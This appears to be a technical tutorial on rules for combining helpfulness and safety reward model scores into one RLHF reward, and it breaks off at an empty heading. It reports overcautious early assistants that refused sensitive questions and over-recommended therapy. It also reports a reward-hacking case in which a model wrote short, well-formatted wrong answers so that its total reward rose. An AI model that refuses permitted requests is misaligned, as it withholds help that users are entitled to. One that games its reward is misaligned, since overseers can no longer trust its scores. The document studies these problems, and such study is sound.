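# Rules for Combining Several Reward Model Scores into One Training Reward

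## Several reward scores, one training signal

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response. Developers train it on human or AI judgements of which responses are better, then use its scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers often use several reward models, or one model with several outputs, so each response gets separate scores for helpfulness, safety and perhaps correctness or length. The usual training algorithms accept only one number per response. A combining rule, or scalarization rule, turns the scores into that number. The choice of rule affects how much safety the trained model loses in exchange for helpfulness, and vice versa.

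### Why developers keep the scores apart

Refusing is a safe response to almost any request but rarely a useful one. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) measured this tension in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two responses. In the other, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, meaning they usually favoured the more harmful or less helpful response.

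Bai and colleagues also saw this tension in trained assistants. At an early stage, many of their models responded to any remotely sensitive question with exaggerated caution, and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The team concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, probably because "I can't answer that" is easy to learn. They partly remedied this by training on a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts. Because they used a single reward model for both qualities, the data mixture determined the balance between them, and nobody could read off that balance or adjust it directly.

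A single reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data can misjudge items that a model trained on only one of them gets right. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models from two families of small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on helpfulness data, harmlessness data, or both. On XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for excessive refusal, the harmlessness models chose correctly in about 99% of cases where refusing was right but only about 6% of cases where answering was right. Of the items that at least one model trained on a single kind of data judged correctly, the models trained on both kinds got 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. Even when they were right, their scores were closer to zero.

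Those retention figures need some care because their yardstick is an imaginary judge who always knows which specialist is right when two disagree about a pair of responses. On the easy AlpacaEval pairs, a plain test of helpfulness, the blended models scored 88% against 87% for the helpfulness specialists. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models did better on both qualities at once and were much less sensitive to the data mixture, so the accuracy case for separate models is strongest for small ones. Some of that case remains for strong models. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports that among its ten best performers, those that did well on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness, and vice versa.

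A second reason to keep the scores separate, which does not depend on accuracy, is that a developer can change the balance between them without training a new reward model. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) varies the weight on helpfulness and gives the remainder to harmlessness, using reward models built on Qwen3 4B. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF as also learning the two from separate labels, with a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost model" for harm. Keeping the scores separate does not settle which one should count for more on a given response.

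### Why training needs one number

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, has the model being trained (the policy) produce a group of responses to each prompt. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As *Decomposer* (2026) notes, GRPO assumes a scalar reward for each output, so the straightforward way to use several rewards is to combine them first.

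This difficulty also arises outside GRPO. If the helpfulness score favours one response and the safety score favours another, no update can make each response more likely relative to the other. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) treats each reward as a separate maximisation problem and notes that, in general, no single policy solves them all. It calls the weighted sum the "dominant practical workaround".

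Some methods combine the rewards later. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward within the group before adding the results. This keeps distinctions that an early sum would erase, but each response still gets one advantage. Other methods combine the gradients, the directions in which each reward would move the model's parameters. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) notes that this takes one backward pass through the network per objective, and that most studies of multi-objective training reduce the rewards to a scalar instead.

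### Two kinds of score

What a combining rule can sensibly do depends on what its inputs mean, and reward models produce two quite different kinds of number.

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model. It says that the probability of a judge preferring response y₁ to response y₀, for prompt x, is

P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)),

where r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the judges' choices. The unit of the score is the logit, the log-odds of a probability: log(p/(1 − p)). A lead of 1 logit means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, a lead of 2 means 88%, and a lead of 4 means 98%.

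The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves each predicted preference unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, since both imply the same preferences. A score of 3.2 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt, and the arbitrary offset can differ between prompts.

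For absolute ratings, annotators grade each response on several attributes, using a fixed scale that usually runs from 1 to 5. The model learns to predict the grades by regression, minimising the squared error. One network can predict all of them, as in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which puts a single linear layer with 19 outputs on top of one language model. A predicted 4 for correctness refers to a written standard, so it has some meaning even without a second response to compare it with.

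Each format loses information. When developers convert ratings into comparisons, a pair graded 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair graded 2 and 3, as the same paper points out. Ratings hide small differences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators both grade and compare the same responses. When two responses had equal helpfulness grades, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The team then trained both kinds of reward model on this matched data. The two kinds performed similarly on RewardBench, a standard test, where the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7 and a regression model that predicted helpfulness alone scored 93.0.

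When accuracy is this close, the choice may depend on the available data. Attribute grades are harder to collect than choices between two responses, and a model trained on too few of them can worsen any combined score that includes it. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model of each kind and aggregated their scores. The pair did worse than the comparison-trained model alone in best-of-k selection (sampling k responses and keeping the one with the highest reward). They propose training both kinds of output as heads, small output layers on one shared network, so that the plentiful comparisons also improve the attribute scores.

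### How a reward changes the model

Write u(x, y) for the training reward, the single number that the combining rule produces. The standard objective is to find the policy π that maximises

average of u(x, y) over responses from π − γ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the starting model and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the new policy's responses. The KL penalty grows as the new policy drifts from the starting model, and γ (gamma) sets its strength. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the penalty is necessary because without it the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several responses tied for the top score, even when the reward is flawless.

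The objective has an exact solution:

π′(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/γ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out, is short. Put the definition of π′ into the objective and, for a given prompt, it becomes γ log Z(x) − γ · KL(π ‖ π′). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π′, so π′ is the best policy.

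Now compare two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) cancels, and what remains is

π′(y₁|x)/π′(y₀|x) = exp((u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₀))/γ) · π₀(y₁|x)/π₀(y₀|x).

A difference in reward between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other. With γ = 1, a difference of 1 multiplies these odds by about 2.7 and a difference of 2 by about 7.4. With γ = 0.1, a difference of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000.

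Two rules can therefore rank every response identically and still train different models. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) gives an example with one raw Bradley-Terry score and γ = 1. One response beats a reference response 99% of the time, and a second beats it 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, a human would see little difference between the two. But their scores differ by 2.3 logits, so training multiplies the odds in favour of the second by ten. The reward model probably cannot make such a fine distinction reliably, in which case much of that shift reflects noise. Best-of-k selection avoids this problem because it depends only on which response has the highest combined reward.

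Real training can stop far short of the exact solution. Bai and colleagues used a penalty strength of only 0.001, at which the formula would multiply the odds by e^1000 for a lead of one logit. Their models did not change anywhere near that much, and the team suspected that such a weak penalty might be unnecessary. The formula is a better guide to which responses training favours, and how strongly relative to one another, than to where a given run will end. Bai and colleagues also saw "no good reason" to use the raw score as the reward. Earlier work had used it and it was simple, but they expected that penalising bad behaviour more heavily might improve the worst outputs.

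### Exchange rates and compensation

With several scores, the shape of the rule also determines how one quality trades against another. The exchange rate, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution, is the number of units one score can fall when another rises by one unit without changing the reward. If a rule puts a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, one extra unit of helpfulness offsets the loss of two units of safety. Compensation is the broader term for a high score on one quality making up for a low score on another.

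Each response can be plotted as a point on a graph, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Curves join the points that receive the same reward, like contour lines on a map. The steepness of a curve is the exchange rate, meaning how much lost safety one more unit of helpfulness makes up for. A weighted sum gives parallel straight lines, so the rate is the same for a dangerous response as for a very safe one. Other rules give curves that bend. If a curve flattens towards the lower right, where responses are helpful but unsafe, each further unit of helpfulness makes up for less lost safety, and for none once the curve is completely flat.

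Each score can be measured against a reference response to the same prompt, whose score marks what counts as good enough. A response's margin is its score minus the reference's score on the same reward. The following example uses four invented responses to one prompt, with Bradley-Terry margins in logits. The percentages give the chance that a judge prefers each response to the reference.

| Response | Helpfulness margin | Safety margin | Preferred on helpfulness | Preferred on safety | Average margin |
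|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% | 1 |
| B | 4 | −2 | 98% | 12% | 1 |
| C | −1 | 3 | 27% | 95% | 1 |
| D | 3 | −1 | 95% | 27% | 1 |

Response A is moderately more helpful and moderately safer than the reference. B is far more helpful but much less safe, and D has the same trade-off to a smaller degree. C is safer than the reference but less helpful. Each response's two margins average 1, so a rule with equal weights gives all four the same reward, though few people would call them equally good. On the map, they lie on one straight line. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that when GRPO adds up the rewards before normalising them, all responses with the same weighted sum receive the same training signal.

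In the exact solution, a reward difference of zero multiplies the odds by exp(0), which is 1, so if the starting model produced B twice as often as A, the trained model will too. If the four responses made up a whole GRPO group, each one's reward would equal the group's average, every advantage would be zero, and the rewards would not push the model toward any of them.

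## Putting the scores on a common scale

In the worked example above, both scores were in logits and measured a response against the same reference. Raw scores from separately trained reward models have different zero points and spreads, and two of them may largely measure the same thing. If a developer combines them without adjusting them first, the exchange rate in training will differ from the one the developer intended. The steps below are in the order a developer would take them, starting with the zero point.

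### The arbitrary offset

Bradley-Terry scores carry an arbitrary offset for each prompt, as explained above. Call it C₁(x) for the helpfulness score h and C₂(x) for the safety score s. In a weighted sum, the shifts separate out:

w₁(h + C₁(x)) + w₂(s + C₂(x)) = w₁h + w₂s + [w₁C₁(x) + w₂C₂(x)].

The bracketed term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when training compares two responses. It therefore does not change the exact solution, GRPO's advantages or best-of-k selection.

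The minimum, min(h + C₁(x), s + C₂(x)), does not split up this way unless the two shifts are equal. In the earlier example, responses A and B have margins of (1, 1) and (4, −2). Adding 5 to every safety score for that prompt leaves each predicted safety preference unchanged but changes the results of several rules.

| Rule | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
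| Minimum | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Safety must exceed 0 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| log σ(h) + log σ(s) | −0.63 | −2.15 | −0.32 | −0.07 |

The shift makes both the minimum and the log-sigmoid sum favour B instead of A. Wang and colleagues point out in their paper on transforming and combining rewards that any non-linear transformation of a Bradley-Terry score is sensitive to such shifts.

Training a reward model on comparisons does not prevent arbitrary offsets, such as 5 extra points for every response to a particular prompt. A fixed safety cut-off on raw scores will therefore be strict on some prompts and lax on others for no good reason. Training on absolute ratings mostly avoids this problem.

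### Centring on a reference

Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt removes the offset:

(r(x, y) + C(x)) − (r(x, y_ref) + C(x)) = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref).

To compute the margin, a developer has to choose a reference, and one that works for one quality can be useless for another. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference, because a refusal is safe enough. A refusal is a poor standard of helpfulness, so for helpfulness they used a quantile, meaning the score that a chosen share of the starting model's own responses fall below.

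To estimate quantiles, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model, scored them, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the 64 scores. They then trained one model to predict the mean from the prompt and another to predict the standard deviation. Assuming that the scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution, the reference value is

predicted mean + s × predicted standard deviation,

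where s (here a fixed multiplier, not a safety score) picks the quantile. Setting s to 0 gives the median, and 0.7 gives roughly the 75% quantile.

Suppose the models predict a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for one prompt. The 75% reference is then 3.05, and a response that scores 3.2 has a margin of 0.15. For another prompt, with a predicted mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the reference is −0.65, and the same score has a margin of 3.85.

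This requires only two models to cover every quantile, but it assumes that scores are normally distributed, and safety scores may well not be. If half of the sampled responses refuse and score 3 while the other half comply and score −3, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 3. The formula then puts the 75% quantile at 2.1, when it is actually 3. For prompts like that, it would be safer to sort the 64 scores and take the 48th. The choice of quantile also matters, because the reference value in a log-sigmoid sum affects the trade-off between the scores.

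Wang and colleagues also tested centring by itself, using only the helpfulness reward. It did not change the results of training, as expected from the algebra when a reward enters linearly. Applying the log-sigmoid without centring, which is equivalent to using a reference of 0 for every prompt, produced a worse model than training on the raw score. Centring is therefore optional for a weighted sum but necessary for the non-linear rules.

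Each score's per-prompt mean also has to be subtracted before the rule combines the scores. GRPO subtracts a per-prompt mean too, but from the combined reward. By then, a rule that takes the minimum has already compared scores with different zero points.

### Unequal spread

If the helpfulness scores of responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 4 logits, the safety scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, a developer who gives each a weight of 0.5 will get a reward that depends mostly on helpfulness. A response one standard deviation above average on helpfulness gains 2 points of reward, while a response one standard deviation below average on safety loses only 0.5. The variance of the combined reward is 0.25 × 16 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.25, and helpfulness contributes 4 of that, or 94%. Each score's influence on the ranking depends on its weight multiplied by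 its standard deviation, so equal weights don't give the two scores equal influence.

Real reward models can differ in scale by far more than a factor of four. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, ran two public reward models on pairs of better and worse responses from RewardBench. On helpfulness pairs, the average gap between the better and worse responses' scores was 6.4 for Skywork-Reward, which has a single output, and 0.08 for ArmoRM, the model with 19 outputs described earlier. If a developer added the two models' scores without rescaling them, ArmoRM would have almost no influence on the result.

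One dominant score can also determine how large GRPO's updates are, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the summed rewards. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses and three rewards, two of which nearly duplicate each other. The third is only weakly correlated with them, but its larger scale gives it 91% of the variance of the sum.

The usual remedy is to whiten each score by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed over a batch of responses. Every score then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (In statistics, whitening also removes the correlations between variables, but in RLHF the word usually means only this rescaling.) In the example with standard deviations of 4 and 1, weights of 0.5 on each whitened score amount to weights of 0.125 on raw helpfulness and 0.5 on raw safety. A gain of one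 logit in helpfulness now offsets a loss of a quarter of a logit in safety, instead of a full logit.

Whitening the combined reward changes only its size relative to the KL penalty, not the balance between the scores. Because the exact solution depends on u/γ, dividing u by 4 has the same effect as multiplying γ by 4. For its Llama 2 chat models, Meta converted the combined score to logits and then whitened it.

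Scores should be centred within each prompt before whitening because a batch contains many prompts. Subtracting one average from the whole batch does not remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt, and those offsets inflate the standard deviation. If safety scores have a standard deviation of 1 among responses to the same prompt, and the offsets have a standard deviation of 3 across prompts, the whole batch has a standard deviation of √(1 + 9), about 3.2. Dividing by it shrinks the differences between responses to the same prompt to less than a third of their intended size.

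Whitening also causes a problem for rules that rely on logits. A margin of 2 means an 88% chance of beating the reference. Dividing it by a standard deviation of 4 gives 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance in a log-sigmoid rule. For these rules it makes more sense to centre the scores without rescaling them.

Even in a weighted sum, equal spread is not always the right goal. In Bradley-Terry units, a wide spread may mean that judges agree strongly about which responses are better, or just that the reward model is overconfident. If nearly all the prompts are about cooking, safety scores ought to vary little, and whitening would magnify unimportant differences.

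The spread of a reward's scores also changes during training. *SAW* (2026) used two equally weighted rewards, one for correctness and one for format, to train a model to call software tools. The standard deviation of the correctness reward, relative to its mean, fell to nearly zero early in training, while that of the format reward stayed much higher for most of the run. This changed the balance of the training signal even though the weights stayed fixed.

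### Normalise first or add first

GRPO already divides by a standard deviation, but normally only after the rewards have been combined into one number. The order matters. Suppose GRPO samples two responses to each prompt and scores them with two pass-or-fail rewards, one for correctness and one for format. For one prompt, the weaker response fails both checks and the better one passes only one, so the totals are (0, 1). For another prompt, the weaker response fails both checks and the better one passes both, so the totals are (0, 2).

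| Totals | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages, adding first | Advantages, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.7071 | (−0.7071, 0.7071) | (−0.7071, 0.7071) |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 1.4142 | (−0.7071, 0.7071) | (−1.4142, 1.4142) |

When a response passes two checks instead of one, the gap between the totals doubles, but so does the standard deviation, so GRPO computes the same advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference.

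We can also normalise each reward separately and then add the results. For totals of (0, 1), the reward that differs contributes (−0.7071, 0.7071), and the reward on which the responses tie contributes zero. For totals of (0, 2), both rewards differ and their contributions add up to (−1.4142, 1.4142), so a response that passes both checks gets twice the combined score of one that passes a single check.

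This is the idea behind *GDPO*, from NVIDIA. It applies the developer's weights to the normalised rewards, adds them, and then standardises the sums over the whole batch so that advantages do not grow with the number of rewards. Without this last step, training occasionally failed to converge. The step also makes GDPO slightly different from GRPO even when there is only one reward. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that if M of the B groups in a batch vary in reward, the step multiplies the advantages by √(B/M), so they double if only a quarter of the groups vary.

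In the tool-calling test, the NVIDIA team trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps, with four responses per prompt, and averaged five runs. On a public benchmark, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and its rate of correct formatting was 80.7%, compared with 76.3%. The gains for the 3-billion-parameter model were smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 points for formatting.

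A second test rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Before this training, the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, scored 29.8% on the AIME competition problems, and 91.5% of its responses ran over the limit. Training with GDPO left its accuracy almost unchanged at 29.4% and reduced the share of responses over the limit to 6.5%. With GRPO, accuracy fell to 23.1% and 10.8% of responses ran over. For the two larger models, GRPO matched or slightly exceeded GDPO's accuracy on several of the other benchmarks.

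*GDPO* attributes these gains to the larger number of distinct advantage values that normalising first produces. One of its results fits that explanation badly. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation distinguishes (0, 1) from (0, 2) and yields somewhat more distinct values than ordinary GRPO, but the model trained this way produced the correct format 0% of the time.

Scale is a more likely explanation. In the tool-calling test, the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. Without division, a prompt whose responses differ only in format produces a much smaller update than one whose responses differ in correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise explains the benefit of GDPO as stopping a high-variance reward from dominating a low-variance one.

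If scale explains most of the benefit, GDPO should help less when the rewards are already on similar scales, and other teams' tests do give mixed results. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* compared the two methods on science questions with format and accuracy rewards, and *CorrGRPO* compared them on programming problems with seven rewards.

| Test | Model | Source | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
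| Science questions, overall score | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| Science questions, overall score | Qwen2.5-1.5B | *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| Science questions, overall score | Qwen2.5-3B | *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* | 68.7 | 68.0 |
| Programming, average pass rate | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | Hu and colleagues | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Programming, average pass rate | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Hu and colleagues | 35.6 | 35.4 |
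| Programming, average pass rate | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Hu and colleagues | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Programming, average pass rate | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Hu and colleagues | 47.3 | 48.9 |

Both teams were promoting their own methods, which came out ahead. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* also writes GDPO's last step as normalising within the group instead of over the batch. With two responses, that would make (0, 1) and (0, 2) identical again, so if the team's code matches its formula, the comparison may understate GDPO's performance.

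Two smaller reports disagree about whether normalising each reward separately helps. *Two is better than one* (2026) used the model's own confidence in its answer as one of the rewards. With separate normalisation, accuracy on the GSM8K arithmetic problems peaked at 73.0% and training held its gains, while a plain combination peaked early and then drifted down. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs, has a chapter on GDPO titled "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed".

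*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* criticizes GDPO on more than benchmark scores, calling it "a form of implicit reward weighting". The description is correct because dividing each reward by its standard deviation and then adding the results is still a weighted sum, with weights that GDPO recalculates for every group. Within a group, a higher score on one quality can still make up for a lower score on another at a constant rate.

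With equal weights, GDPO gives all four responses A to D from the earlier example an advantage of zero, just as GRPO does. Each response's two margins add up to 2, so a response that is above average on helpfulness is below average on safety by the same amount, and the normalised scores cancel.

With unequal weights, normalising each score before summing can give different advantages to responses with the same weighted sum. *BalCapRL* cites this as a reason for normalising first, because it preserves information about trade-offs. But the most balanced response does not necessarily get the highest advantage. With weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, responses with scores of (2, −1), (1, 1) and (0, 3) all have a weighted sum of 0.9. GDPO favours (2, −1), the most helpful and least safe response, because helpfulness has the larger weight.

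Learned scores raise a further concern that these tests could not reveal, because most of them used rewards that a program can check. Four responses with safety scores of 2.00, 2.02, 2.04 and 2.06 get exactly the same normalised scores as four with −3, −1, 1 and 3. If the scores are logits, the safest response would beat the least safe in 51% of comparisons in the first group and more than 99% in the second. Dividing by the group's own standard deviation erases that difference and can turn noise into a strong training signal. A developer with Bradley-Terry scores could instead centre them within each prompt and divide by a standard deviation calculated over the whole batch.

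A model can still learn the easier rewards first when all the rewards are on the same scale. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.09, because the model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers.

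### Scores that overlap

Suppose a developer averages three whitened scores, for helpfulness, correctness and safety, and the helpfulness and correctness scores are almost identical. The reward is then close to (2h + s)/3, where h is helpfulness and s is safety. A one-unit gain in helpfulness offsets a two-unit loss in safety, even though every weight is one third. Adding more scores that measure general quality would further reduce the influence of safety. Whitening does not prevent this because it treats each score separately. Taking the minimum of the scores largely avoids the problem, since min(h, h, s) equals min(h, s).

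A correlation matrix of the scores shows the problem. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) calculated these correlations for ArmoRM in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on HelpSteer, a set of human-graded responses, used it to generate one response to each of 400 new prompts, and scored the responses with ArmoRM.

| Score | Correlation with helpfulness | Pairs on which human grades disagree with helpfulness |
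|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.98 | 3% |
| Coherence | 0.91 | 7% |
| Complexity | 0.10 | 20% |
| Verbosity | −0.16 | 23% |

With a correlation of 0.98, correctness and helpfulness are nearly the same score. If each is whitened to a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 2 + 2 × 0.98 = 3.96. Adding an uncorrelated safety score with a variance of 1 brings the total variance to 4.96, and correctness and helpfulness account for 80% of it.

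With one response per prompt, though, these correlations compare responses to different prompts, and a hard prompt can lower every score at once. Training compares only responses to the same prompt, so a more relevant check is to sample several responses to each prompt, subtract each score's average for that prompt, and correlate the remainders. The last column of the table also compares responses to the same prompt. Excluding ties, human graders preferred different responses for helpfulness and correctness in only 3% of pairs, which suggests that the overlap on HelpSteer is real.

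Shared flaws can also produce a high correlation. Tsoi and Dönmez repeated the exercise on UltraFeedback, a dataset graded by GPT-4, and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 between helpfulness and honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Although training should then have improved both scores in each pair, the second score fell at every weight they tried. The trained models wrote up to about 970 words per response and repeated themselves constantly. When the researchers blocked repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. A correlation measured before training may therefore not hold afterward, so developers should measure it again on the trained model's responses.

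Another check is to compare the directions in a reward model's internal activations that correspond to different qualities. Nadaf did this for four qualities, using the cosine of the angle between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosines ranged from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM and from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork-Reward. Similar directions are a reason to suspect double counting, but they do not measure how strongly the scores correlate on real responses.

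Some correlation between attribute scores is natural and harmless. Zhang and colleagues expect the scores to rise together because a better response tends to be more helpful, correct and coherent. Two scores with a correlation of 0.5 can still disagree often, and those disagreements may be the reason for having both.

When two scores are near duplicates, the simplest fix is to drop one or average them before assigning weights. Another is to subtract the shared part, as ArmoRM does when it removes the influence of verbosity from its other scores. Full statistical whitening would remove every correlation at once, but it is risky with near duplicates. If two scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.98, their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.2, and much of that may be noise. Full whitening would scale up this difference until it had as much influence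 on the reward as the safety score.

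## Adding the scores with fixed weights

The simplest combining rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

u(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y).

Here r₁ to r_K are the K scores for response y to prompt x, and w₁ to w_K are positive weights that the developer chooses before training. The weights commonly add up to 1, as in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025). The balance between the scores depends only on the ratios between the weights, since doubling every weight has the same effect on the exact solution as halving the KL penalty.

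The exchange rate between scores i and j is fixed at w_i/w_j, whatever the prompt and however high or low the scores already are. This assumes that a unit of safety is worth as much helpfulness in a request for a poem as in a question about drug doses. A weighted sum also subtracts the same amount of reward for each logit of safety lost, whether the response is very safe or borderline. If a response's safety margin over the reference falls from 4 logits to 3, the chance that a judge prefers it on safety drops from 98% to 95%. If the margin falls from 1 to 0, the chance drops from 73% to 50%. Under this rule, enough helpfulness can also make up for any degree of harm.

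The rule still has practical advantages. The arbitrary offsets of Bradley-Terry scores don't affect it, and even equal weights can work well. In *SPARD*, Zhi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on 5,400 chat prompts, with a language model judging the responses on eight criteria such as correctness and fluency. When the judge graded each criterion separately and the team took the mean of the grades, the trained models averaged 48.5 and 62.2 across seven benchmarks. When the judge was given all the criteria in one prompt and produced a single overall score, the models averaged 45.6 and 61.7.

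### The policy that a weighted sum produces

The ideal policy for a weighted sum has a simple relationship to the policies that training on each reward alone would produce. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derive it from the exact solution given earlier. For reward i alone, the best policy is

π_i(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r_i(x, y)/γ) / Z_i(x).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

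r_i(x, y)/γ = log(π_i(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + log Z_i(x).

Now put the weighted sum into the exact solution and replace each r_i/γ with this expression. The Z_i(x) terms are the same for every response to the prompt, so they disappear into the overall constant. What remains is

π_w(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 − W) · π₁(y|x)^(w₁) · … · π_K(y|x)^(w_K),

where W is the sum of the weights and ∝ means "proportional to". If the weights add up to 1, the starting model's exponent is zero and the result is a geometric mixture, which multiplies the policies' probabilities together after raising each to the power of its weight.

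A geometric mixture differs from an ordinary average of the policies. The table below uses responses B and C from the earlier example and a new response E, which has a margin of 0.8 on both qualities. In this example, the starting model produces only these three responses, equally often, and γ = 1. The last two columns combine the policy trained on helpfulness and the policy trained on safety with equal weight.

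| Response | Helpfulness margin | Safety margin | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on safety | Geometric mixture | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | −2 | 95% | 1% | 35% | 48% |
| C | −1 | 3 | 1% | 89% | 35% | 45% |
| E | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4% | 10% | 29% | 7% |

The ordinary average is equivalent to tossing a coin to decide which of the two models answers. It rarely produces E because each model rarely does. The geometric mixture produces E far more often because E is not extremely unlikely under either model. With equal weights, though, a response that is ten times less likely under the safety-trained policy can still compensate by being ten times more likely under the helpfulness-trained one.

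If the weights add up to more than 1, the starting model's exponent is negative, and the mixture moves away from responses that are likely under the starting model. Liu and colleagues show the danger with a single reward, where a weight above 1 is equivalent to a weaker KL penalty. They asked mixtures of two versions of the chat model Zephyr-7B how to make a fake credit card. With a weight of 0 on the version trained on preferences, the mixture gave instructions, and with a weight of 1 it warned against doing so. At a weight of 10, it still gave a warning, but the text was becoming incoherent.

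The formula suggests that a developer could try new weights without retraining, by training one model per reward and mixing the models' probabilities while generating text. The exact mixture would require a sum over every possible response, so Liu and colleagues mix the probabilities one token at a time. This is an approximation, because a word that both models rate as likely may lead to continuations that only one of them rates as likely. In a summarisation test, they trained a model at one KL strength and imitated five other strengths by mixing it with the starting model. They also trained models from scratch at those five strengths for comparison. A language-model judge gave the imitations and the retrained models similar win rates. However, as the mixing weight rose above 1, the two groups differed more in how often they assigned a higher probability to the summary that people preferred.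 These tests used one reward at a time, so they are only indirect evidence for mixing several.

Mixing probabilities also requires running every model at once. Rewarded soups, an alternative that uses less compute, averages the models' parameters instead, but Liu and colleagues found that this reduced performance when they tried it on Zephyr. Ghari and colleagues warn that a merged model may do badly on every reward if the separately trained models have moved far apart. They also warn that training on the sum of the rewards can neglect a reward that conflicts with several similar ones. As a compromise, they train one model per reward for m steps, average the parameters, and repeat.

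With m = 1, the method is equivalent to training on the weighted sum, because averaging models that have each taken one gradient step from the same point is the same as taking one step along the averaged gradient. With m equal to the whole length of training, the method is a rewarded soup. The team proves that training approaches the best weighted loss, though the guarantee is looser when the rewards' individual optima differ more. The proof assumes that the losses are convex in the model's parameters, which the team acknowledges may not hold in practice.

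### Choosing the weights

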